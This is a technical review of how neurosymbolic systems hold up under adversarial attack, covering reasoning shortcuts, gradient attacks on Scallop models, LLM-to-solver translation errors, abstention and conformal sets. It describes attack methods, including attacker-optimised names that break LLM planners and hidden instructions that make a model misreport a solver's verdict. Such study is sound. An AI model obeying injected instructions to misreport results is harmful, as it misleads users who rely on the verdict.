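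Rules that narrow the set of possible outputs make a system safer only if they exclude the harmful ones. If a trusted map shows that there is no road to the left, a rule can exclude "left" whatever a vehicle's camera image contains, but the vehicle could still choose "forward" at a red light. If the traffic light also transmits a trusted signal when it is red, a rule can then exclude "forward" too, and misleading the camera about the light no longer helps an attacker.

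A shield is a symbolic layer that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that violate a specification. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. The rules of multiplication exclude the output 13 in every context, so a designer who wants to prevent it needs no such assumptions. In the driving task, a designer cannot exclude "forward" everywhere, because it is harmful in some scenes and necessary in others. The rules have to exclude it when the light is red, and the only evidence about the light comes from the image that the attacker has altered.

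## Symbols that do not mean what the rules assume

Even without an attack, a network can learn during normal training to assign the wrong concept to a whole class of ordinary images while the system's answers stay correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) described this early on and called it a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as any other but does not match the true concepts.

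A shortcut is a substitution of symbols that the network makes every time without lowering accuracy, so training does not remove it. More examples or better training do reduce ordinary misclassifications, because those usually lower accuracy. A shortcut also differs from an adversarial error, which needs an attacker, and from a lucky accident, as when a network adding a 3 and a 5 happens to read both as 4s.

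### Counting the readings that fit the labels

In Marconato and colleagues' main example, a vehicle must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. Each training example consists of an image and the correct action, with no label for the light or the pedestrian. Here are three of the ways in which a network could read the four possible scenes:

| True scene | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Merged reading | Action |
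|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | both | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | both | stop |
| Both | both | both | both | stop |

All three give the correct action in every scene, and so do others. A network can read each of the four scenes in four ways, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible ways to read all four. To match the labels, it must read the empty road as empty, because only that leads to "go", but it can read each of the other three scenes as any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". So 1 × 3³ = 27 readings fit every label, and 26 of them are shortcuts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that, in general, an output that follows from M different concept combinations multiplies the count by M^M.

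Swapping pedestrians and red lights does no harm until someone changes the rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. When there are pedestrians on the road, the network outputs "red light", so the ambulance drives on.

### Why more examples do not help

Training compares the predicted action with the correct one. All 27 readings predict the correct action in every scene, so they have the same error, and the training objective does not favour the correct reading. More images would not help, because they would only repeat the same four scenes.

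Marconato and colleagues tested this on two tasks, the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits, with training data that contained every combination of concepts. They used DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method that gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For each method and task, they collected 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On parity, every model had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one.

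Three quite different methods failed in the same way because the number of shortcuts in which each scene has one fixed reading depends on the rules, the data and what the network can learn, not on how the system reasons. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For instance, if every training pair adds up to 3, a network can swap 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 and still get every sum right.

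### What narrows the choice

The models in that experiment could process all the inputs together. When Marconato and colleagues forced them to process each input separately, the share of models with shortcuts fell to zero on both tasks. Shortcuts disappear on the addition task because a pair of 3s, for example, has the label 6, and a network that classifies both images in the same way can only get 6 by classifying each as a 3. DeepProbLog's original digit network classifies one image at a time, so it has no shortcut available if the training data contains all pairs.

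Reading each symbol separately does not always eliminate shortcuts. For the exclusive or of two bits, 16 of the 256 possible readings fit the labels, and reading the bits separately still leaves one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 1. Separate reading is also hard to arrange in a street scene, where the traffic light and the pedestrian appear in the same image and the system must first locate them.

The training data must also cover enough cases. Suppose one network receives only the traffic light as input and another only the pedestrian. If the training data includes all four combinations of red light or not and pedestrian or not, only the correct reading of the symbols fits the data. But if every red light in the data comes with a pedestrian, the first network can output "no red light" for every image and the system will still take the right action on all the training data.

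Marconato and colleagues tested gaps of this kind with digit pairs. They trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits, and all their models read the images separately. Without any remedy, the models predicted sums with F1 scores between 85.1 and 99.3. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections.) Their scores for the digits were close to zero:

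| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With concept labels and an entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| With both of these and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all the digits about equally often. Reconstruction requires it to keep enough information to redraw the image. No single remedy worked reliably for any of the methods, and networks trained with the semantic loss still learned poor concepts even when all three were combined.

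Training on several tasks that share concepts also narrows the choice of readings. Suppose the training data consists of two pairs, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit. If the labels are the products 20 and 6 instead, eight readings fit. If the system must predict both sums and products, four fit. The network can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on order. One more example, such as two 4s with the sum 8, would show which digit is the 4.

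In a similar experiment with three pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues measured concept scores near zero after training on sums and between 37.6 and 78.1 after training on products. Training on both raised the scores to at least 98.3. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts differently.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. If they cover every concept in every scene, only the correct reading fits them. On photographs of real traffic, with 21 concepts and four actions, DeepProbLog trained on actions alone scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. With concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. Part of the problem was that annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many images, and the network learned to predict them as absent too.

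Researchers have since looked for remedies that need fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that methods without concept labels, such as reconstruction and the entropy penalty, fail on the harder tasks in rsbench, a set of benchmarks for the quality of learned concepts. The paper proposes a prototype-based architecture and shows that it greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if the network's internal features form clusters.

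In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that the way a system couples rules with learning is critical. This is consistent with the result that different methods share the same shortcuts, because a method can make training less likely to end in a shortcut without removing the shortcut from the set of solutions that fit. According to the August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues, finding an effective remedy that does not require extensive labelling is still an open problem.

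### A single dot that carries the answer

Richards and colleagues found a shortcut by inspecting the concepts, then measured the system's robustness to attack. The task, called Pathfinder, is to determine whether a line connects two dots in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Their neurosymbolic system, built with Scallop, outputs a possible dot for each of the 1,024 pixels and a possible link for each of the 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels. The rules then derive the answer from these dots and links. The purely neural model uses the same convolutional network, followed by one learned layer that outputs yes or no.

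When Richards and colleagues plotted the reported dots and links, they found nearly the same pattern for every image. The network gave its answer by switching a single dot on or off. It had learned to classify the image without the rules and used them only to pass on the result.

They attacked the models with ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.03. Their attack success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. The last column follows from the other two.

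| Model | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.21 |
| Neurosymbolic, k = 1 | 0.727 | 0.971 | 0.02 |
| Neurosymbolic, k = 3 | 0.734 | 0.990 | 0.01 |

Someone who compared only the accuracies would have chosen a neurosymbolic model, perhaps for its readable concepts. Those concepts did make the shortcut visible, which is an advantage over a network without them.

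Richards and colleagues write that the shortcuts lead to greater vulnerability. Their experiment supports an association, but it cannot separate the shortcut's effect from that of the rest of the design, because it includes no neurosymbolic model that had learned the right concepts. The shortcut also may not explain the whole difference. A system that classifies in the network and signals the result through one dot is in effect an ordinary classifier, so it should lose about as much accuracy as the neural model, not far more. Correct concepts could also be fragile in this task, since removing one link from the reported line can break the connection. In a speech task, where Richards and colleagues report no shortcut, their neurosymbolic models were still easier to attack than the neural one.

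Richards and colleagues limited this attack to ten steps, compared with 100 for the digit tasks, because the neurosymbolic models were slow to evaluate. A longer attack might have lowered the neural model's accuracy further and narrowed the gap. A better test of cause would be to train the same neurosymbolic model with labels for the dots and links, confirm that it reads them correctly, and attack both versions in the same way.

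### Symbols invented to reach the right answer

A shortcut can arise even when the rules are correct. If the rules are wrong or incomplete, a network may have to output false concepts to get the right answer. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) calls both cases symbol hallucination. In one of its examples, a question about family relationships, the program could not derive the answer from the facts in the text. The network, trained with Scallop, wrongly output that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, and the program then reached the right answer.

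Stein and colleagues compared such trained systems with a simpler method: prompting a large pretrained model to extract the symbols and passing them to the same kind of program. They looked at questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got wrong. Scallop's symbols were correct for none of these questions about family relationships, 14% of those about images of simple objects, and 16% of those about plant leaves.

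Human raters judged the symbols for the leaves. Most disagreed with Scallop's labels for the leaf's edge (58.8%) and shape (60.0%). They agreed so little with each other about texture that people probably cannot judge it from the photographs. A network that outputs the "correct" texture has therefore probably learned which answer the program needs.

Stein and colleagues selected questions on which a model with no training on the task had failed, which favours questions where accurate symbols don't lead to the right answer. These percentages therefore don't describe Scallop's symbols in general, but they show where much of its lead on those questions came from.

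They propose the prompted arrangement itself as the remedy. Nobody trains the pretrained model on the program's answers, so training does not reward it for inventing symbols that make those answers correct. If the program is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, and a person can see why. Prompting was less accurate on three of the five data sets, by 11 percentage points for sums of five digits, 25 for handwritten formulas and 31 for leaves. It was more accurate on the other two, by 39 points for family relationships and 15 for the simple objects. The gaps generally shrank as the models grew, so newer models may have closed more of them.

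Stein and colleagues also found that prompted models lost less accuracy with a little random noise added to the images, but they did not test adversarial inputs. A pretrained model may use the word "pedestrian" in its usual sense and still miss a pedestrian in an image that an attacker has altered.

### What a margin over misnamed concepts measures

A large concept margin protects a system only if an attacker has to flip each concept separately, and a shortcut can make several flip at once. In the merged reading of the driving example, the network reports both a light and a pedestrian when the scene contains only a red light. Both reports depend on the same lamp, so an attack that hides it removes both, even though they appear to be two independent reasons to stop, with a margin of two.

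A shortcut can even make a sensible defence dangerous. Suppose a network has learned the swapped reading, and a designer replaces its "red light" concept with a trusted radio signal from the traffic light. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian. Before the change, the vehicle would have stopped for the reported red light. Now the trusted signal overrules that report, and the vehicle drives on because it has no other reason to stop.

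Formal proofs have the same weakness if they refer to concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of verifying that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The verifier has to rely on a network's learned concept of a pedestrian. If the network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, the proof would cover scenes that contain red lights instead. Corallo and colleagues write that an attacker could in theory exploit shortcuts to corrupt the reasoning while the output still looks consistent, but they did not test such an attack.

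Some guarantees do not depend on what the concepts mean. The rules of multiplication still exclude a product of 13, even if the network classifies every 3 as a 7. The input margin of the final decision also keeps its meaning, because it concerns only the pixels and the output.

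## Measured robustness against comparable neural models

An attack on a system's final answer involves only the input and the output, so researchers can use it to compare neurosymbolic and neural systems regardless of what their concepts mean. Richards and colleagues made this comparison with Scallop on six tasks. On Pathfinder, the network had learned a shortcut, and the neurosymbolic models lost almost all their accuracy. On the other five tasks, the outcome depended on what the rules had to do.

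### The same network with and without rules

For each task, both kinds of model use the same neural network to process the input. In the digit tasks, the neural model passes the network's features through two learned layers to get the answer, and the neurosymbolic model replaces those layers with a Scallop program. Any difference under attack should therefore come from the part after the network, or from how training with that part shaped the network.

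The attacker knows the whole model, including the rules, and uses projected gradient descent. The budget, which limits the change to any single pixel or sound sample, is 0.03 for digits and photographs, 0.007 for leaves and 0.001 for speech. The attack runs for 100 steps on digits and photographs and 200 steps on leaves and speech. Richards and colleagues lowered the budget for leaves because the attack always succeeded at 0.03.

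The attack success rate, as in the Pathfinder results, is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes. A model that falls from 80% to 60% accuracy has a rate of 0.25. A model that falls from 60% to 50% has a lower rate of 0.17, even though it gives more wrong answers under attack, so the rate means little without the clean accuracy.

In the first digit task, the model adds the digits in two, three or five images. In the second, it counts how many of the images show a 3 or a 4. The neurosymbolic figures are for k = 3, where Scallop keeps the three most likely proofs of each answer. With k = 5, the success rates differ by less than 0.02.

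| Task | Images | Clean accuracy, neural | Clean accuracy, neurosymbolic | Attack success, neural | Attack success, neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Sum | 3 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.181 | 0.066 |
| Sum | 5 | 0.283 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.104 |
| Count | 2 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.054 | 0.032 |
| Count | 3 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| Count | 5 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.314 | 0.090 |

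The neurosymbolic model does better in every row, and its lead grows with the number of images.

### Why the lead grows

Some arithmetic that is not in the paper helps to explain this. Suppose an attack spoils each image with the same probability a, independently of the others, and one spoiled image is enough to change the answer. A model with n images then keeps its answer with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, which gives

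a = 1 − (1 − attack success rate)^(1/n)

| Images | Sum, neural | Sum, neurosymbolic | Count, neural | Count, neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 61% | 2.2% | 7.3% | 1.9% |

In the neurosymbolic model, the loss per image hardly changes as images are added. Its network reads each image separately, and the attacker's budget per pixel stays the same, so no single image becomes easier to misread. In the neural model, the learned layers also have to combine the images, and each image becomes more vulnerable as that job gets harder. The rules remove this added vulnerability, but each extra image still gives the attacker another chance to cause an error. If the loss stayed at 2.2% per digit, the same attack would spoil about half of all sums of 30 digits.

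Counting loses less accuracy than adding because some of the network's errors don't change the count. If the network misreads a 7 as a 1, the sum changes, but the number of 3s and 4s does not.

### A baseline that had not learned to add

The most striking result, 0.991 against 0.104 for sums of five digits, is the least informative because the neural model got only 28.3% of these sums right before any attack. Five digits have 46 possible sums, and Richards and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to the rarity of very small and very large sums in the training data. A model that gets most sums wrong probably gets many of the others right by a narrow margin, so a small perturbation can easily change those answers.

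Their experiments with less training data support this explanation. For sums of three digits, the same neural design had these results:

| Share of training data | Clean accuracy, neural | Attack success, neural | Clean accuracy, neurosymbolic | Attack success, neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.279 | 0.739 | 0.945 | 0.096 |
| 25% | 0.931 | 0.335 | 0.964 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0.975 | 0.181 | 0.978 | 0.066 |

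The attack removed three quarters of the neural model's correct answers when its clean accuracy was about 28%, but less than a fifth once the model had learned the task. Much of the 0.991 therefore probably reflects a failure to learn addition. Having addition built in as rules is a real advantage, but it is separate from robustness.

The counting task is a fairer test because both models learn it well. With five images, their clean accuracies are 97.5% and 98.1%, but the attack removes 0.314 of the neural model's accuracy and only 0.090 of the neurosymbolic model's. The models match most closely with three images and a quarter of the training data, where both have a clean accuracy of 97.8%. The attack's success rate is then 0.120 against the neural model and 0.075 against the neurosymbolic model. This advantage is smaller, but differences in clean accuracy cannot explain it.

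### Tasks where seeing is the hard part

The other three tasks need no arithmetic. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The network outputs 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", and a table maps these to a class. For leaves, the concepts are shape, edge and texture, and the answer is one of 11 classes. For speech, the network outputs phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and the program matches them to one of 13 words. The ranges cover the different values of k.

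| Task | Clean accuracy, neural | Clean accuracy, neurosymbolic | Attack success, neural | Attack success, neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.772 | 0.708–0.715 | 0.972 | 0.943–0.973 |
| Leaves | 0.863 | 0.809–0.850 | 0.600 | 0.679–0.786 |
| Spoken words | 0.862 | 0.848–0.877 | 0.664 | 0.810–0.869 |

On CIFAR-10, every model's accuracy under attack falls below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the differences between them don't show which is more robust. Richards and colleagues write that the neural model keeps the higher accuracy, but they report 2.2% for it and between 1.9% and 4.1% for the neurosymbolic models.

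Richards and colleagues built their table from the fewest concepts that would tell the ten classes apart, and eight of the classes differ from another class in only one concept. A cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, and a deer from a horse only in having antlers. The minimum distance between classes is therefore 1, and one wrong concept can be enough to change the class. Retractable claws are also rarely visible in a small photograph. The network probably has to recognise the cat before it can predict the claws, so the concept is as hard to predict as the class, and the rule that maps concepts to classes adds almost nothing.

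The neurosymbolic models did worse than the neural ones on leaves and speech. One possible reason is that a neurosymbolic model needs several correct concepts from the same input, and an attacker may have to spoil only one. Richards and colleagues did not test this. They also trained the two kinds of speech model with different loss functions, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

The results for leaves also show that tests with ordinary image distortions can be misleading about how well a model resists attack. Richards and colleagues measured how much accuracy the models lost to blur, noise and similar distortions. The neurosymbolic model with k = 5 lost the least (0.275, compared with 0.302 for the neural model), but it lost the most under attack (0.786).

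Corallo and colleagues found that protection against backdoors depends strongly on the logic of the task. Against test-time attacks, exact rules help when the alternative is a network that has to learn the same operation from examples, but not when the operation is a simple lookup and the hard part is recognizing the image or sound.

### Was the attack strong enough?

The high attack success rates on CIFAR-10, leaves and speech prove that the neurosymbolic models are fragile on those tasks. A stronger attack might still narrow the gap on leaves and speech, where the neural models have more accuracy left to lose. The low success rates on the digit tasks are harder to interpret, because the attack may have been poor, and rules can make an attack fail without making the system safer.

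Projected gradient descent follows the gradient from the answer back to the pixels. By the chain rule, this gradient is

∂P(y)/∂x = Σ_i ∂P(y)/∂p_i · ∂p_i/∂x

where p_i is the probability of concept i. The first factor is the sensitivity of the answer to that concept, and it comes from the rules. It can be tiny even when the system is easy to break. For the majority rule over nine concepts, it was 0.0004.

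A small factor in the gradient does not stop the attack by itself, because when the change per pixel is limited, the usual version of the method uses only the direction in which each pixel should move and takes a step of fixed size. The attack fails if the gradient is exactly zero or points the wrong way. The gradient is zero almost everywhere if the system rounds each concept to yes or no before it applies the rules, because a small change in the pixels then usually leaves the rules' inputs unchanged.

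Exclusive or shows how a gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose an image contains two binary digits, and the network gives each a probability of 0.9 of being a 1. The probability of an odd number of 1s is then 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. An attacker who wants the answer "odd" follows the gradient, which favours lowering both probabilities equally. If they fall together to 0.5, the probability of "odd" is also 0.5, and the attack gets stuck because the gradient is zero. Changing either digit's probability alone makes no difference while the other is 0.5. Lowering only the first probability, to 0.1, would have raised the probability of "odd" to 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.82. The probabilities for two real digits will rarely move exactly together, but an attack can still waste many steps this way.

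An attack aimed directly at the concepts does not need gradients through the rules. The attacker picks one concept and a wrong value that would change the answer, perturbs the input until the network outputs that value, and then runs the rules. For a sum, the attacker can try each image separately and leave the others unchanged, so errors cannot cancel. For the counting task, the attacker has to turn a 3 into something like an 8, because turning it into a 4 leaves the count unchanged. If this attack made many more answers wrong than the attack through the rules, poor gradients would explain the low success rates. Richards and colleagues report no such attack, no repeated attempts from random starting points, and no search that works without gradients.

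Some indirect evidence suggests that the attack used by Richards and colleagues worked properly. The same method removed at least 94% of the neurosymbolic models' accuracy on CIFAR-10, so gradients can pass through Scallop. If the rules had interfered with the attack, it would probably have become less effective as the number of digits grew, but the loss per digit hardly fell. Richards and colleagues suspected that unlikely proofs might give an attacker useful information, so they reduced k to 1 after training. On the tasks with three images, this changed the success rates by at most 0.004.

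The small perturbation budget is a more serious limitation. The advantage was measured with a change of 0.03 per pixel. With a change of 0.11, Chen and Zhao's network misread nearly every digit they attacked. Their network was a different one, but the advantage may also disappear at 0.11.

Testing a range of budgets would show where that happens and would also check the attack. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so nearly every attempt should succeed, and many failures would mean the attack is flawed.

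### Renamed problems for a language model and a solver

When a language model translates a problem for a logic solver, the model plays the role of the vision network and its translation plays the role of the concepts. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) compares such a system with language models that answer on their own.

The neurosymbolic system, LINC, has the language model translate each problem ten times. The solver Prover9 then determines whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. LINC discards the translations that Prover9 can't parse and takes a majority vote among the rest. For comparison, the same language models answered directly or after writing out their reasoning step by step, also with a vote among ten attempts.

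The test set has 81 problems, each in two versions. In the second version, other researchers had replaced important nouns with implausible ones. If "dog" becomes "teapot" throughout a problem, the premises sound absurd, but the same conclusions follow from them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each version. It omits the differences printed in the paper because some of them do not match the accuracies beside them.

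| Language model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85 → 44 | 88 → 62 | 60 → 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 65 | 88 → 86 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93 → 81 | 89 → 90 | 70 → 74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 69 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 → 48 | 93 → 73 | 60 → 56 |

LINC's accuracy never changes by more than 5 percentage points (four problems), and none of its changes is statistically significant. Direct answers get significantly worse with all five models, and step-by-step reasoning gets significantly worse with two. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the neurosymbolic system is more robust but less accurate overall.

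"More robust" here means only that accuracy changes less. Even on the renamed problems, step-by-step reasoning is 5 to 23 points more accurate than LINC with each of the five models. These are all fairly small open models, and a larger model might translate better.

### Rejected translations and wrong ones

As with Logic-LM, some translation errors stop the solver and others go unnoticed. Researchers usually report the two separately. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) explains that one figure gives the share of translations that run and another gives the accuracy among those that do.

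On a larger set of 204 problems, Prover9 rejected 341 of LINC's 2,040 translations. Typical errors were missing brackets and relations used with two arguments in one premise and one in another, such as Likes(x, y) and Likes(x). These errors are easy to notice, and the vote can often compensate for them.

A translation that runs but is wrong gives no such signal. In one of the paper's examples, the language model uses "Dog" in one premise and "CuteDog" in another. The translation doesn't state that a cute dog is a dog, so Prover9 can't connect the premises and returns "uncertain".

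These wrong translations probably cause most of LINC's wrong answers. With the smaller Qwen model, LINC answered 85 of the 204 problems incorrectly. The 341 rejected translations could have left at most 34 problems without a usable translation, so at least 51 of the 85 wrong answers came from translations that Prover9 accepted.

Correcting errors in a translation's formal language does not correct its meaning. When Bansal and colleagues sent Prover9's error messages back to the language model, more translations ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning.

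Counting wrong answers can also underestimate the number of wrong translations. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that incorrect formulas can still lead to the right verdict. They also note that nothing in a formula fixes what its symbols mean. Renaming every predicate would not change the logic. The same lack of fixed meaning causes reasoning shortcuts in vision.

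### Natural changes in wording

Renaming nouns is an easy test for a solver because names play no part in logic, but other changes make the translation harder. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) added irrelevant sentences, such as "All dresses are clothes", to logic problems. Averaged over seven language models, accuracy stayed between 73% and 74% when the models answered by themselves, but fell by 4% to 11%, depending on the kind of sentence, when they translated the problems for a theorem prover. A model that answers by itself can ignore a useless sentence, but a model that translates may try to formalise it and produce something the prover can't parse.

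Hoppe and colleagues also inserted a single negation into a premise, so that "all men are mortal" might become "all men are immortal" and the correct answer was reversed. This time both approaches got worse, by 12% to 13% on average. The figures for GPT-4o mini, the most accurate translator on the unchanged problems, separate the two kinds of translation error:

| Change to the problem | Translations that the prover could read | Correct answers |
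|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 84% |
| Irrelevant logical sentences | 74% | 73% |
| A negation | 99% | 64% |

When the prover could not read a translation, Hoppe and colleagues guessed the answer, which is right half the time. Unreadable translations alone would therefore explain about 8 of the 11 points lost to irrelevant sentences. They explain none of the loss after a negation, because the prover could read almost all of those translations. Some of that loss may come from the data, because the negated set was smaller and had a different mix of answers. But Hoppe and colleagues conclude that the translations often failed to express the negation correctly. Monitoring only for rejected translations would therefore miss the effect of negation, which was the most harmful change.

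Changes that preserve a problem's meaning can also lower accuracy. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made at most two small changes to each problem and had GPT-4 translate it for a solver. Replacing a name with a pronoun or an indirect description lowered accuracy by about 0.27 on average, and using synonyms lowered it by about 0.22. Changes to grammar lowered it by between 0.11 and 0.13. The main cause was what they call symbol drift, in which the model gives one concept two symbols, such as one for "student" and another for "pupil". In the renamed problems, by contrast, each new noun replaced the old one consistently.

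Rewording the input can also improve results. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) tested how well language models translate mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reworded the statements, the share of its own translations that Lean accepted on the first attempt rose from 37% to 47%, but GPT-4o mini's share fell from 10% to 7%. Moore and Shah produced the new wording by translating the formal statements back into ordinary language, so it may have been closer to the formal version than the original text was. The acceptance rates also do not show whether the translations kept the right meaning.

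### Wording chosen by an attacker

None of these studies searched for the wording that would do the most harm. Hoppe and colleagues call their irrelevant sentences adversarial but chose them at random. Their results, like those for blurred images, measure damage that occurs by chance and may greatly underestimate what an attacker could do.

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a language model to invent misleading names for the actions, objects and properties in a planning problem. A second language model then tried to solve the renamed problem, and the first received a reward whenever the plan failed. The invented names lowered planning performance by over 70%, although the problems were as solvable as before and the renaming would not have affected a symbolic planner.

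The solver has that invariance, but the translator that writes its input does not. Obadinma and Zhu attacked models that make plans, so their figure does not measure how often a translator would fail. But a translator, like a planner, has to read the names and use them consistently, so the stability that Bansal and colleagues found with hand-picked nouns is weak evidence of stability with names that an attacker has optimised.

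An attacker can also target the step after the solver finishes, when a language model in many of these systems reports the verdict to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) describes an attack in which instructions hidden in untrusted text make the model report the opposite of a correct verdict. The user can then receive a false answer even when the translation is faithful and the proof is valid.

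## Design choices that limit or worsen the damage

Two systems with the same trained network and the same rules can fail differently under the same attack, depending on how the network is connected to the rules and what the system does when the predicted concepts break a rule.

### Repairing an answer or withholding it

A system that detects a conflict can repair its output to fit the rules or abstain, giving no answer. In Teso's example, the system must output two digits that add up to 5. The correct digits are 1 and 4, and the attacker makes the first network predict a 2. The table uses the weak and strong attacks from that example and adds an attack on both images.

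| Attack | Digits the networks report | Answer with repair | Answer with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Weak, first image | 2, 4 | 1, 4 | none |
| Strong, first image | 2, 4 | 2, 3 | none |
| Both images | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

Abstention prevents the strong attack from making the second digit wrong as well. But it also withholds an answer under the weak attack, even though repair would have corrected the error. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can therefore succeed with a smaller perturbation if the system abstains. How much this matters depends on what happens after the system abstains. A program that sorts photographs can pass the image to a person, but a vehicle on a motorway must keep driving or stop, and an attacker may be able to cause a crash by forcing emergency stops.

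Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested abstention in classifiers that can give an image several labels. In their introductory example, the labels are cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle. The rules are that cats are animals, motorbikes are vehicles, no vehicle is an animal, and every image has at least one of the labels. Each rule becomes a penalty between 0 and 1. For "cats are animals", it is

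penalty = cat · (1 − animal)

where each word stands for the network's score for that label. The system adds up the penalties, with a weight for each rule, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

As an illustration, suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a motorbike so that the scores are 0.9 for cat, 0.2 for animal, 0.1 for motorbike and 0.9 for vehicle. The rule about cats gives a penalty of 0.72, and with equal weights the total penalty is about 0.92. An attacker who knows the rules would also raise "animal" to 0.95 and lower both "vehicle" and "motorbike" to 0.05. The total then falls to about 0.14, although the image still shows a motorbike.

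The informed attacker has to control all four labels, which usually takes a larger perturbation. Melacci and colleagues found in experiments that an attack using the rules could bypass the check, but only by changing the image more. They leave open how hard the rules would be for a real attacker to work out. Anyone can guess that cats are animals, so secrecy probably protects only rules that depend on specialist or private knowledge. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that searches a graph of label dependencies for the smallest set of labels it can change together while keeping the output consistent.

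A system that can abstain also rejects some ordinary images. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the ordinary images they used for tuning. If one image in 1,000 comes from an attacker, the system would reject about 100 ordinary images for every attack it catches, so almost all the rejections people review would be false alarms.

### Giving several possible answers

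A system can also indicate uncertainty by returning a set of answers. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The paper's system, COCOCO, builds one set of concept combinations and one set of outputs. It then keeps an output only if some combination in the first set produces it, and keeps a combination only if it produces some output in the second set. One round of this filtering is enough to make the two sets consistent.

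In the digit-addition example, suppose the system keeps only digits with a probability of at least 0.25 and sums with a probability of at least 0.1. The first digit must then be 3, the second can be 5 or 6, and the remaining sums are 8, 9 and 13. Neither pair of digits adds up to 13, so the system answers "8 or 9".

The attack from the first section swapped the probabilities of 5 and 6 in the second image, which changed the single best answer from 8 to 9. The set remains "8 or 9" and still contains the right answer. If a stronger attack raises the probability of 6 to 0.9 and leaves 0.05 each for 5 and 0, the set shrinks to "9", and the system looks certain of a wrong answer.

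The 90% guarantee doesn't cover either attack. It requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the examples that set the cut-off, which roughly means that both come from the same source in no special order. An attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation breaks this condition. The guarantee also requires the rules to produce the true output when given the true concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the guaranteed share falls linearly as the rules become less accurate.

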